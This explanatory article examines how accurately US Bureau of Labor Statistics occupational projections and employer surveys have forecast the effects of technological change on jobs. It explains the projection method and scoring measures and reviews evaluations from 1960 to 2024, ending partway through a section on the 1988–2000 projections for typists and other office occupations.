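# How well employer surveys and occupational projections have forecast technological change

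## What projections and employer surveys are, and how they are scored

An occupational projection is an estimate of how many jobs each occupation will have in a future year, usually ten years ahead, if stated assumptions about the economy hold. Governments publish these estimates to help students, training agencies and lawmakers plan. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces them. Its *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026) projects that total employment will grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It projects that nurse practitioner jobs will increase by 41 percent and that office and administrative support jobs will fall by 4 percent.

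In employer surveys, researchers ask managers what they expect to happen to their own workforce, or to jobs in general, over the next quarter, year or five years. Economists who compare survey answers or occupational projections with later events usually call both forecasts. BLS objects to that word for its own projections, and its reasons affect what counts as an error.

### Building an official projection

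Before 1960, BLS analysts relied mainly on informed judgement (Rosenthal 1999, *The quality of BLS projections*). In 1966 the bureau published its first numerical projections for detailed occupations, using a table of occupations by industry that is still central to the method. BLS filled that table from the ten-yearly census until 1980, and has since used its own survey of workplaces.

The calculation chapter of BLS's *Employment Projections* describes the present procedure in six steps, which project the labour force, the whole economy, final demand, industry output, industry employment and occupational employment, in that order. An invented economy with two industries (insurance and hospitals) and three occupations (clerks, nurses and managers) illustrates the arithmetic. In the base year, the last year of actual data, insurers have 400 jobs and hospitals have 600.

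BLS projects the labour force by multiplying the Census Bureau's projected population in each age, sex, race and ethnic group by the group's projected participation rate, the share who work or are looking for work. To project each rate, analysts extend its past trend, using a transformation that keeps the rate between 0 and 100 percent. If the invented economy will have 1,840 people aged 16 or over in the target year, and 62.5 percent of them will participate, its labour force will be 1,150.

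BLS enters its labour force figure into a macroeconomic model, along with assumptions about productivity, inflation, energy prices and government policy. The model always reaches full employment in the target year, meaning the only unemployed people are those between jobs. If 50 people in a labour force of 1,150 are between jobs and everyone else has one job, total employment is 1,100.

The model also yields gross domestic product, which BLS divides into purchases by households, firms, governments and foreigners, commodity by commodity. Those final purchases leave out whatever firms use up along the way. A car needs steel, and steel needs iron ore and coal. BLS traces these chains with input-output tables, using the formula

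g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

The vector e lists final purchases by commodity, and g lists the output of every industry. B gives the amount of each commodity an industry uses per dollar of its output, D gives the share of each commodity that each industry makes, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose insurance output rises from $40 million to $48 million, and hospital output from $60 million to $77 million.

To turn output into jobs, BLS estimates from past data how an industry's hours of work vary with its output, with its wages relative to its prices, and with a time trend that stands in for technical change. Analysts then compare the productivity this implies with history and adjust it where they expect a break from the past. If output per job rises from $100,000 to $120,000 in insurance, insurers still need 400 jobs. If it rises from $100,000 to $110,000 in hospitals, hospitals need 700. The total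 of 1,100 jobs matches the total from the macroeconomic model, as BLS requires.

In the last step, BLS uses the staffing pattern, which is each occupation's share of an industry's jobs. It multiplies an occupation's share in each industry by that industry's projected jobs, then adds the results across industries.

| | Share of insurance jobs, base year | Share of insurance jobs, target year | Share of hospital jobs, both years | Total jobs, base year | Total jobs, projected |
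|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 60% | 50% | 20% | 360 | 340 |
| Nurses | 10% | 12.5% | 70% | 460 | 540 |
| Managers | 30% | 37.5% | 10% | 180 | 220 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,100 |

For clerks the sum is 400 × 0.50 + 700 × 0.20 = 340.

The table already accounts for a new technology, since the analysts expect claims software to cut the clerks' share of insurance jobs from 60 to 50 percent. If they had kept the share at 60 percent, the projection would have shown 380 clerks, an increase from the base year instead of a decline. Because the shares must add up to 100 percent, the cut also raises the shares of nurses and managers, and BLS staff review such side effects by hand. They rely on articles, interviews with experts, historical data and outside projections, and they allow for changes in what an industry produces, who employs the workers, how productive an occupation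 is, which occupation does a task, and whether a person or a machine does it. These judgements can be right about the direction of a change but wrong about its size. Rosenthal wrote in the introduction to Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri's *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (1997) that BLS analysts in 1984 expected word processors to reduce the need for typists but projected a smaller decrease than the one that occurred.

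BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* explains that technology can also enter a step earlier, through industry productivity. If the software raises output per job in insurance to $150,000, insurers need only 320 people for the same output. The labour force has not changed and the model still ends at full employment, so it adds the other 80 jobs in hospitals. A projection made this way can show an occupation collapsing but not mass unemployment, because the second step assumes full employment.

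### Projection and forecast

BLS distinguishes forecasts, which try to predict actual outcomes in the near term, from projections, which work out the long-term trends that follow from a set of assumptions. BLS assumes that broad social and demographic trends will continue, that no major war, natural disaster or pandemic will occur, that laws with large economic effects will not change, that the economy will be near full employment, and that the overall pace of technological change will match past experience. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* for 2025–35, BLS warns that actual values will differ when these assumptions fail.

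The distinction matters most when a projection turns out wrong, because either the assumptions or the analysis may be at fault. A recession in the target year breaks an assumption, even if the analysts reasoned well. With typists, the analysts asked the right question but underestimated the answer. BLS has separated these two kinds of error from the start. When it published projections for 1975, Rosenthal notes, it explained that they applied to any year in the mid-1970s that fitted the assumptions. Under its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, BLS now compares its projected output and unemployment with estimates of what they would have been at full employment. Because of the pandemic, it did not evaluate the 2010–20 projections.

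This defence also covers errors about technology, because the pace of technical change is one of the assumptions, and BLS states that its methods are not designed for extremely rapid structural change. If a new technology removed jobs much faster than earlier ones did, the published figures would be badly wrong, but the projection would not be refuted on its own terms. That is logically fair, but less help to a student who chose a course because of the figures. BLS counts students, career counsellors and officials who allocate training money among its users, and they have to act on a single projection. It is therefore reasonable to score projections as forecasts, provided the scorer also checks whether a miss came from the business cycle or from a misjudgement about occupations.

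### Who answers an employer survey

Employer surveys ask managers what they expect and add up the answers, without needing a model of the economy, so the results depend heavily on who fills in the form. The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation behind the Davos meetings, surveyed chief executives and heads of personnel, training and strategy at leading global employers for *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025). Duke University runs the CFO Survey with two regional branches of the US central bank. It goes mostly to finance chiefs, along with owner-operators, controllers and others who make financial decisions, according to the Richmond Fed's *About the Survey*. Other surveys go to single workplaces, where a plant or branch manager may answer. A plant manager can see which tasks a machine has taken over on that site but may know little of head office's investment plans, while a finance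 chief is more likely to know the budget than the tasks.

A survey's answers represent the kinds of employers in its sample. The World Economic Forum surveyed over 1,000 employers with more than 14 million workers in total, an average of roughly 14,000 each. Their plans are much more informative about very large companies than about restaurants and repair shops. The CFO Survey's panel ranges from small firms to the biggest US corporations. About 300 executives take part each quarter, and some two-thirds of them have answered before, the Richmond Fed reports. Repeat participation lets researchers compare what a firm expected with what it later did.

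Survey results also depend on how firms are weighted. Suppose a survey covers nine firms with 10 workers each, which all expect to grow, and one firm with 910 workers, which expects to cut staff. The share expecting growth is 90 percent if every firm counts equally and 9 percent if firms are weighted by their number of workers. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees one without its definition can easily mistake it for the other. Neither measures the number of jobs gained or lost, because a firm that expects to cut staff may mean two people or two hundred.

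Managers may be answering about their own firm or about the whole economy. The Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026) reports that finance chiefs gave the US economy an average rating of 61.7 on a scale from 0 to 100 in February and March 2026. In the next quarter, their optimism about the economy fell while their optimism about their own firms rose, according to *Richmond Fed Finds CFOs Trust Own Firm's Prospects Over US Economy*, from the trade outlet PYMNTS. Managers have private knowledge about their own firms, but they mostly have the same news about the economy as everyone else. Even so, their plans for their own firms do not add up to a national total, because one firm may plan to take business from another and surveys miss firms that do not yet exist.

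### Scoring a forecast

Ten years later, the invented economy has 1,000 jobs instead of the projected 1,100, because fewer people joined the labour force than expected and a recession cut hiring. Clerks hold 260 of the jobs, nurses 580 and managers 160. In the formulas below, P is projected employment in an occupation and A is actual employment.

**Absolute percent error** is the size of the miss, whatever its direction, relative to what happened:

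|P − A| ÷ A × 100

For clerks this is 80 ÷ 260, or 30.8 percent. For nurses it is 6.9 percent and for managers 37.5 percent. The unweighted mean counts every occupation equally and is 25.1 percent. The weighted mean counts each occupation by its share of actual employment, which is the same as dividing the sum of the misses by the total number of actual jobs. That gives (80 + 40 + 60) ÷ 1,000, or 18 percent. The two means can differ widely. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas 2005) reports 45.2 percent unweighted and 15.0 percent weighted for 338 occupations projected from 1988 to 2000, because the largest percentage errors were in small occupations.

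The measure can also produce much larger errors when an occupation shrinks unexpectedly than when it grows unexpectedly. If 100 jobs are projected and only 10 remain, the error is 900 percent, but if 10 are projected and there turn out to be 100, it is 90 percent. A few occupations that technology has nearly eliminated can therefore dominate an unweighted mean.

**Direction of change** is the share of occupations for which the forecaster correctly predicted growth or decline. The projection correctly showed clerks declining and nurses growing, but it showed managers growing when they declined. It therefore scores two out of three, or 67 percent. The measure ignores the size of the change, so the score would be the same if clerks had disappeared.

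**The dissimilarity index** compares shares of employment instead of numbers of jobs:

½ × Σ |P ÷ total P − A ÷ total A| × 100

The projected shares were 30.9, 49.1 and 20 percent, and the actual shares were 26, 58 and 16 percent. The gaps of 4.9, 8.9 and 4 points add up to 17.8, and half of that, 8.9 percent, is the proportion of jobs that the projection put in the wrong occupation. The shortfall of 100 jobs in the total does not affect the index, so the index suits projections that assume full employment. BLS's latest scorecard, *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, reports the sum without halving it, so its 19.6 for detailed occupations corresponds to an index of 9.8.

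**Spearman's rank correlation** shows whether the forecaster put occupations in the right order of growth. With d as the difference between an occupation's projected and actual rank, and n as the number of occupations,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation (ρ) of 1 means perfect order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the exact reverse. The projection ranked managers first, nurses second and clerks last. In fact, nurses came first, managers second and clerks last. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5.

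None of these numbers has a set threshold for a good forecast. Rosenthal, who headed the BLS projections office, proposed in 1997 that users ask whether perfect figures would have changed their decision. If not, the error did not matter to them. This is sensible advice for a student making one choice, but users cannot tell from it whether the forecasters knew anything that others did not.

### Naive benchmarks

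A naive benchmark is a forecast that requires no expertise and uses only data available at the time. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt 2010) compares the BLS projections with four of these benchmarks. The first, called the static model, keeps each occupation's share of total employment unchanged. The second and third carry forward growth from the previous ten and five years, and the fourth fits a straight line through the past decade. BLS now uses the static model as its benchmark for occupations.

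Applied to the invented economy, with the same projected total of 1,100 jobs, the static model gives 396 clerks, 506 nurses and 198 managers.

| Measure | Projection | Static benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute percent error, unweighted | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Absolute percent error, weighted | 18.0% | 24.8% |
| Right direction | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Dissimilarity index | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | none (all grow equally) |

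Here the analysts' work improved the forecast. But suppose there had been 400 clerks ten years before the base year. Employment of clerks would then have already fallen by 10 percent, to 360, and another 10 percent fall would leave 324. That is closer to the true 260 than the analysts' 340, so extending the past trend would have forecast employment of clerks better than the analysts did.

The comparison is necessary because occupations usually change slowly. A forecast that repeats this year's shares will put most of the next decade's jobs in the right occupations, so a low error may reflect only this slow change. Stekler and Thomas found a rank correlation of 0.64 between projected and actual growth across 174 industries, but plain extrapolation also scored 0.64. It is especially easy to score well on direction. In a growing economy the static model has every occupation growing, and Wyatt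 found that it did slightly better than BLS on that measure. A forecaster who cannot beat such a rule has shown no skill at predicting the trend, but may still be useful, for instance by explaining it. Surveys can be tested the same way, and a natural benchmark is that each firm's headcount stays the same.

Even when projections beat the benchmark, interpreting the result requires some caution. BLS publishes projections only for the target year, so each round gives one result per occupation, and anything unusual about that year affects the score.

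### When the classification changes

All these measures assume that an occupation is defined the same way at the start and end of the decade, and often it is not. In the most extreme case, which Wyatt cites, BLS's survey of workplaces counted 8.3 million managers in 1998 and 5.9 million in 2006. Companies may have cut managers, but Wyatt thought a narrower definition of "manager" was the more likely cause. The drop made BLS appear to have overprojected seven of the nine managerial occupations in the evaluation.

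Statisticians can translate old occupation codes into new ones with a conversion table called a crosswalk. This works when one old occupation becomes one new one, or when several merge. When several old occupations turn into several new ones, statisticians can't tell how many workers moved from each old occupation to each new one unless some employers reported under both systems at the same time. Wyatt had no such records and could score only about half of the occupations BLS had projected. By Rosenthal's count, evaluators could score 47 percent of the occupations in the 1960–75 projections, 19 percent for 1980–90 and 70 percent for 1984–95.

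The missing occupations are unlikely to be a random selection, because officials revise the codes partly to capture new kinds of work. They probably include many of the occupations that technology has changed most. A good average score for the remaining occupations may therefore overstate how well forecasters foresee technical change.

The "actual" figures also have errors. Rosenthal gives the example of an occupation that BLS projects at 11,000 and later counts at 10,000, a miss of 10 percent. If the survey behind the count has a standard error of 10 percent, the true number could be anywhere from 9,000 to 11,000, and the projection could have been exactly right.

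BLS recently changed how it handles new occupation codes when it scores its projections. For the 2012–22 projections, it scored only occupations that matched one to one between the old and new systems. For 2014–24, BLS says it mapped all occupations to the new system, combining some and dividing others by past employment ratios. The comparison now includes every job, but some of the figures used in the score are estimates.

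## United States official projections checked against outcomes, 1960 to 2024

BLS published its first detailed occupational projections at the end of a national scare about automation. President John F. Kennedy had called for a four-year programme to retrain workers whose skills automation had made obsolete, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). In August 1964, with unemployment at 5 percent, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that its task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. By February 1966, when the Commission published *Technology and the American Economy*, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent.

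An appendix volume to that report contained BLS projections to 1975 for 162 occupations. BLS had issued numerical projections in 1960, but only for broad groups such as clerical workers. Until the mid-1960s, a separate analyst made the projection for each occupation, usually by extending its past trend. Readers of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the BLS career guide, saw only phrases such as "growth is expected to be slow".

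BLS projected that total employment would grow by 33 percent between 1960 and 1975, and it grew by 31 percent. This is weak evidence that BLS understood automation. It calculated the total from the projected labour force and an assumed unemployment rate, as it still does, so the method could not have predicted mass unemployment. Farm employment is a better test, because farms were losing workers quickly. BLS projected a fall of 38 percent, and the actual fall was 43 percent. Its 1960 projection, which ran only to 1970, was much less accurate, because BLS projected a fall of 18 percent in farm employment and the actual fall was 40 percent. But BLS built the later projection from 1964 data, so its analysts already knew what had happened in the first four of the fifteen years.

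### Four rounds from 1960 to 1995

In 1999, Rosenthal compiled BLS's evaluations of four rounds of detailed projections. In the table, small occupations had fewer than 50,000 workers in the rounds ending in 1975 and 1980, and fewer than 100,000 in the rounds ending in 1990 and 1995. Large occupations had at least 600,000 workers in the first two rounds and at least 500,000 in the last two.

| Round | Occupations scored | Average absolute percent error | Error, small occupations | Error, large occupations | Right direction | Wrong direction | Projected gains that became losses |
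|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 76 | 20.8% | 32.4% | 11.2% | 84% | 12 | 11 |
| 1970–80 | 64 | 22.4% | 29.5% | 10.1% | 78% | 14 | 12 |
| 1980–90 | 132 | 21.1% | 25.6% | 14.5% | 81% | 25 | 24 |
| 1984–95 | 348 | 24.0% | 29.0% | 12.2% | 72% | 96 | 80 |

BLS never checked its projections to 1985 against outcomes, because it had made them under a very different set of occupation codes. It also did not check a set of 1978–90 projections that the *Handbook* had not used. In *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment*, Rosenthal (1992) says this second omission matters little because that set's figures for 1990 were nearly identical to those in the 1980–90 projections.

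The errors in the table did not shrink over time, although BLS collected more data and improved its models. Small differences between rounds mean little because the number of occupations scored changed so much.

Projection errors were roughly two to three times as large for small occupations as for large ones. Part of the gap is noise, because surveys sample few workers in small occupations and so estimate their employment less precisely. The gap matters for forecasting technological change because the occupations that a new technology creates usually start small.

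Across the four rounds, BLS projected the wrong direction for 147 occupations, 127 of which lost jobs after BLS had projected a gain. Some of that imbalance is expected, because if analysts project growth for nearly every occupation, nearly all their mistakes about direction will be of this kind. The share of actual declines that BLS foresaw is more revealing. Of the 348 occupations scored for 1984–95, 117 lost jobs, and BLS had projected a decline for only 37 of them.

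Rosenthal wrote that there seemed to have been "a reluctance to project employment declines", and counted only 39 occupations for which BLS projected declines in the 1984–95 round. BLS's detailed results for that round imply at least 53, still a small fraction of the 500 occupations projected. BLS changed its procedures after its evaluations revealed this bias, and for 1996–2006 it projected declines for 125 occupations.

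Rosenthal also argued that some of the misses were milder than they look. In 1960–75, BLS had projected growth of less than 10 percent for six of the eleven occupations that unexpectedly shrank, and the *Handbook* would not have recommended a career on that basis. In 1980–90, almost half of the 24 occupations that unexpectedly lost jobs had gained jobs between 1983 and 1990 in another BLS data series. These are fair points about individual occupations, but they do not explain why BLS missed about two-thirds of the declines in 1984–95, when the occupation codes were stable.

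BLS also investigated the errors in its 1984–95 projections by recalculating them in two ways. In one version, it kept its projected staffing patterns but used each industry's actual 1995 employment. In the other, it kept its projected industry employment but used the actual 1995 staffing patterns. The largest source of error was the staffing patterns, through which technology mainly affects the projections. Roustabouts, who do manual work in oil fields, were one exception, because BLS misjudged the oil industry's employment more than its staffing patterns. The projection for roustabouts was about 190 percent too high. Correct staffing patterns would have reduced the error to 115 percent, while correct industry employment would have reduced it to 38 percent.

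### Skilled jobs in the 1980s

At the start of the 1980s, some analysts relied partly on BLS projections to predict that new technology would create mostly low-skilled jobs. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, compared those projections with outcomes. In 1981 BLS projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would make up 28 percent of job growth between 1978 and 1990. By 1989 they had made up 52 percent. Factory operatives, labourers, farm labourers and service workers accounted for 9 percent of the growth, compared with a projected 34 percent. BLS expected the number of machine operators to rise by 14 percent, but it fell by 10 percent.

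Bishop and Carter then tested a simple rule that extended the 1972 to 1980 trend in each major occupational group's share of employment to 1989. The rule missed the groups' growth by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The BLS projections missed by 13.3 points, barely less than the 13.6 points from assuming that every group would grow at the same rate. They acknowledged that their choice of years had helped the rule, because high unemployment in 1980 inflated the share of professional jobs and made the trend steeper. Correcting for unemployment raised the rule's average error to 8.4 points, still well below that of BLS.

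Bishop and Carter blamed a change of method. To project the 1970s, BLS had extended trends in staffing patterns from the 1950 and 1960 censuses, adjusting them where analysts saw a reason to. Its average errors were 59 percent smaller than those of the equal-growth rule for 1966–75, and 45 percent smaller for 1970–80. Around 1980, BLS replaced the census with a workplace survey that offered far more detail but had covered most states only once. With no trend to extend, BLS mostly assumed that staffing patterns would not change. Bishop and Carter wrote that even in later years, BLS staff regarded projecting a big change as "going out on a limb".

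The BLS projections and Bishop and Carter's rule of extending past trends both missed the slowdown in clerical jobs that the microcomputer caused. Businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers in total by 1980, so the past data reflected almost none of their effect on clerical work.

BLS published the criticism in its own journal with an editor's note that the 1983 change in occupation codes would make the 1990 projections extremely difficult to evaluate. That objection had some force. Bishop and Carter had adjusted for the new codes, and their finding on low-skilled jobs held in both the household survey and the workplace survey. But when they measured professional and technical jobs with the workplace survey, the BLS error disappeared. The figures for managers conflict even more sharply. Bishop and Carter found that managerial employment grew by 57 percent from 1978 to 1989, against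 a projected 20 percent, while Rosenthal found that it grew by 12 percent from 1980 to 1990, against a projected 17 percent.

Rosenthal agreed that BLS had badly underprojected professional jobs, which grew by 37 percent in the 1980s rather than the projected 18 percent, but traced much of the error to causes other than technology. BLS had expected the number of college teachers to fall because the population aged 18 to 24 was shrinking, but colleges recruited older students and a larger share of young people enrolled. Employment of vocational teachers followed a similar pattern, and the number of registered nurses grew much faster than BLS expected.

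The 1984–95 round is a cleaner test because far fewer codes changed. BLS again underprojected managerial jobs, which grew by 33 percent instead of 20 percent, and professional jobs, which grew by 36 percent instead of 21 percent. But total employment also grew by 22 percent instead of 15 percent, so BLS underprojected most kinds of work. Professional, technical and managerial jobs made up 38.5 percent of the growth, close to the projected 35.5 percent. Bishop and Carter had written in 1991 that only a massive reversal of recent trends could make the 1995 projections come true, but the projections nearly came true on the measure they had used and in BLS's own data. Their criticism is therefore strongest for the 1981 projections, made when BLS had the least information about how staffing patterns were changing.

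### More projected declines: 1996 to 2006

Apart from the 1988–2000 round, which Stekler and Thomas evaluated, the 1996–2006 round was the first to be scored after BLS became more willing to project declines. Wyatt could compare about half of the occupations. For these, the average absolute percent error was 31.4 percent unweighted and 17.6 percent weighted by employment, and BLS projected the right direction of change for 67.1 percent. The unweighted error and the share with the right direction were both worse than in any of the four rounds Rosenthal evaluated, although the new occupation codes caused some of the misses.

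Wyatt's dissimilarity index of 4.2 percent makes the projections look much more accurate than they were, because the occupations Wyatt could not score, which held about half of all jobs, add nothing to the sum. For the smaller set of occupations with data back to 1986, the index was 7.6 percent. On this set, BLS narrowly beat a straight line fitted through the previous decade (7.9 percent) and the static model (8.1 percent).

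The results for office and communications work are the most informative about technology.

| Occupation | Projected change, 1996–2006 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | −15% | −73% |
| Telephone operators | −47% | −67% |
| Computer operators | −32% | −55% |
| Data entry keyers | +6% | −28% |
| Switchboard operators | +4% | −25% |
| Travel agents | +24% | −29% |
| Desktop publishers | +74% | +5% |

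BLS foresaw the decline of typists, telephone operators and computer operators but projected declines that were too small. It projected growth for data entry keyers, switchboard operators and travel agents, but employment in all three fell by at least a quarter. The error for typists may be exaggerated because employers may have reported some former typists as secretaries under the new codes. BLS expected the number of secretaries to fall by 3 percent, but it rose by 23 percent.

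Large errors also had causes other than technology. BLS expected construction to add 500,000 jobs, but the industry added about 2 million during the housing bubble, and the number of construction managers nearly doubled. BLS projected a decline in mining, but mining grew because the oil price rose unexpectedly. BLS also overestimated manufacturing employment in 2006 by 3.3 million jobs.

### The Great Recession

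In 2015, BLS evaluated its projections to 2006, 2008 and 2010 together. It left out occupations because their classification had changed, so BLS has not evaluated its occupational projections for 1998–2008 and 2000–10, which covered much of the period in which businesses adopted the internet.

BLS could still check its projections of total employment and employment by industry. For 2010 it had assumed 4 percent unemployment and a growing economy, but that year followed the deep recession of 2007–09, and employment was lower than in 2000. BLS had also judged that manufacturing employment had reached its lowest point, and it projected slight growth in both rounds. The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, projected declines, and its average error for manufacturing over the three rounds was smaller than BLS's.

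A recession in the target year can dominate any score based on employment levels, as Stekler and Thomas warned in 2005. BLS projected that employment would grow by 14.8 percent between 2002 and 2012, but it grew by 0.9 percent. Almost every occupation's projected level was therefore too high, whether or not the analysts had understood the occupation. For this reason, BLS now scores its projections mainly by each occupation's share of employment.

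### Scorecards since 2012

According to its *Projections Evaluations* page, BLS has published evaluations for target years from 2012 onwards in a standard format designed to make them comparable over time. The table shows the results, halved to convert them into dissimilarity indexes, with the static model as the benchmark. It omits the 2010–20 round, which was not scored.

| Round | Projected growth | Actual growth | Index, detailed occupations: BLS | Benchmark | Index, 22 major groups: BLS | Benchmark |
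|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 14.8% | 0.9% | not published | not published | 3.35 | 5.55 |
| 2004–14 | 13.0% | 3.4% | 6.80 | 7.80 | 2.65 | 4.75 |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 7.25 | 7.90 | 3.35 | 4.80 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 7.35 | 7.90 | 4.05 | 4.70 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 8.55 | 8.90 | 4.35 | 5.05 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 9.80 | 10.55 | 4.80 | 5.75 |

The errors in total growth and in composition are largely independent. In 2002–12 BLS made its worst error in the total, yet its index for major groups was 40 percent below the benchmark. In 2012–22 it came within 2.4 percentage points of the total but beat the benchmark by much less. The two errors also have different causes. BLS attributed its underprojection of growth in 2012–22 to a faster-growing labour force and lower unemployment than it had assumed, and its error in 2014–24 to the recoveries from the Great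 Recession and the pandemic. Neither explanation concerns technology's effect on particular occupations. Because BLS assumes full employment, that effect can appear only in the composition.

The benchmark assumes that the mix of jobs will not change, so its index measures how much the mix did change. By this measure, 10.55 percent of jobs shifted between occupations from 2014 to 2024, compared with 7.9 percent from 2006 to 2016. Some of the increase may come from the method, because BLS included occupations with changed codes only in its 2014–24 score. The BLS projections had slightly less error than the benchmark in each of these rounds: 8 percent less for 2006–16, 4 percent less for 2012–22 and 7 percent less for 2014–24.

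The margin is wider for the 22 major groups, at 17 percent in 2014–24. In every round with both scores, BLS removed more error across these groups than across the hundreds of detailed occupations. This suggests that BLS judged the growth of broad kinds of work reasonably well, but that its judgements about occupations within those groups added little or no accuracy.

The direction scores look better than the share errors but are harder to interpret. BLS correctly projected whether employment would rise or fall for 86 percent of occupational groups in 2014–24 and 77 percent in 2012–22. The 78 percent it reported for 2006–16 counts detailed occupations, so the figures do not show an improvement. Four of the 22 major groups lost jobs between 2014 and 2024, so a forecast of growth for every group would have been right for about 82 percent of them.

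BLS has also reported how often it correctly identified the occupations that would grow faster than the economy as a whole. This score removes the effect of the total and may be the one that matters most to career advisers. BLS was right 57 percent of the time in 2002–12, 58 percent in 2004–14, 57 percent in 2006–16 and only 52 percent in 2008–18, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Its direction score for 2004–14 was 82 percent.

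### Which groups supplied the gain

The scorecard for 2014–24 shows where BLS did better than the benchmark. The figures below are percentage points of total employment, before halving. A negative number means the benchmark was closer.

| Major group | Benchmark error, 2014–24 | BLS error, 2014–24 | Error BLS removed, 2014–24 | Error BLS removed, 2012–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
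| Production | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Personal care and service | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Sales and related | 1.69 | 1.55 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Management | 2.11 | 2.17 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.46 | −0.44 | −0.24 |
| All 22 groups | 11.5 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

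Office support, production and healthcare practitioners accounted for 1.69 of the 1.9 points, and the gains and losses in the other groups nearly cancelled out. BLS removed almost all of the benchmark's error for healthcare practitioners, about two-thirds for production workers and only 30 percent for office support. It did worst on management, whose share of jobs changed more than any other group's, and its projection there was slightly less accurate than assuming no change.

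Production was also the largest source of BLS's gain over the benchmark in 2006–16, although that scorecard adds up errors in detailed occupations and so uses a different scale. Office support contributed only 0.08 of the 1.3 points gained.

These successes mostly concern shifts that had been under way for decades, such as the move from factory work to healthcare. A rule that extended past trends would have predicted at least some of them. Such a rule beat BLS in Bishop and Carter's test and came close in Wyatt's, but the standard occupational scorecards include only the static benchmark, which assumes the job mix won't change. They show that BLS knew the mix would change, but not whether its analysts predicted more than past trends would have.

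Past trends can also mislead, most clearly in manufacturing. After overprojecting manufacturing employment for 1996–2006, BLS projected a decline to 11.4 million jobs in 2024, but employment grew to 12.8 million, according to BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation*. The projection was still closer than BLS's benchmark for industries, which extends the trend of the previous ten years and gave 8.4 million, but those ten years included the Great Recession.

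BLS projections can be close for total employment but far off for individual sectors, as they were for transportation and warehousing. For 2022, BLS was only 2 percent too low on total wage and salary employment but 29 percent too low on this sector. For 2024, it was 6 percent too low on the total and 28 percent too low on the sector. The growth of online shopping is a likely reason for the sector's error, which would mean that BLS underestimated a technological change. The pandemic probably contributed too, and the scorecards do not separate the two effects. They also lack a recalculation with actual staffing patterns, like the one done for 1984–95, which would at least separate the growth of industries from changes in how they use labour.

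Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimates that the total change in the job mix has historically been two to three times as large as BLS projected, even though BLS often had the direction right. Heppner finds the largest misses where technology changed the work. BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 percent, despite early signs of demand, and it grew by 553 percent. Occupations that grow this fast usually start small, so a miss like this barely affects the dissimilarity index, though it would matter a great deal to a student deciding whether to train as a data scientist.

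## The 1988–2000 projections, office computers and the internet

In November 1989 BLS published projections to the year 2000 for nearly 500 occupations. Over the period they covered, American offices adopted desktop computers, email and voice mail, and the public began to use the web. Unusually, two teams evaluated the projections. Alpert and Auyer (2003), both BLS economists, compared them with outcomes in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*. Stekler and Thomas, working under a BLS contract at George Washington University, then tested them against naive benchmarks.

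Both teams scored projections for 338 occupations. Alpert and Auyer had dropped leftover categories such as "all other managers", occupations whose definitions had changed, and any with 25,000 workers or fewer in 1988. The scores therefore leave out new kinds of computer work. BLS added three computer occupations to its list between 1989 and 1998, and by 2000 about a million people worked in them, for whom it had made no projection.

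The "actual" figures for 2000 are partly estimates. BLS adopted new occupation codes that year, so Alpert and Auyer applied each industry's 1998 staffing pattern to its 2000 employment. Their results therefore do not reflect any change in staffing within industries during the last two years of the dot-com boom.

BLS projected that total employment would grow by 15.3 percent, but it grew by 21.7 percent, so the projection was 7.6 million jobs too low. As in other rounds, that error is weak evidence about how well BLS foresaw technological change, and the results for individual occupations are much more informative.

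### Typists, packers and travel agents

| Occupation | What BLS expected of technology | Projected change, 1988–2000 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, except legal and medical | Office automation would slow growth | +13.2% | −2.0% |
| Word processors and typists | Word-processing equipment would reduce demand | −6.2% | −51.1% |
| Computer operators | More computers would need more operators | +29.0% | −12.0% |
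| Data-processing equipment repairers | More computers would need more repairs | +61.2% | +14.3% |
| Travel agents | No effect foreseen | +54.1% | −6.2% |
| Cashiers | Bar-code readers would slow growth | +13.2% | +42.4% |
| Hand packers and packagers | Better tools and equipment would reduce demand | −11.8% | +60.5% |
| Electrical and electronic assemblers | Robots would replace workers | −43.6% | +4.0% |

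The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected to see 385,000 more secretaries by 2000, the seventh-largest projected gain of any occupation. Instead, their number fell by 59,000. BLS's *Evaluating 1988–2000 employment projections* (2004) attributes the decline to better office technology, which made secretaries more productive, and to managers doing more routine office work themselves. Alpert and Auyer add that one secretary increasingly served several managers.

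With typists, BLS had the right direction and the right cause. It projected a loss of 61,000 jobs, and the actual loss was 503,000.

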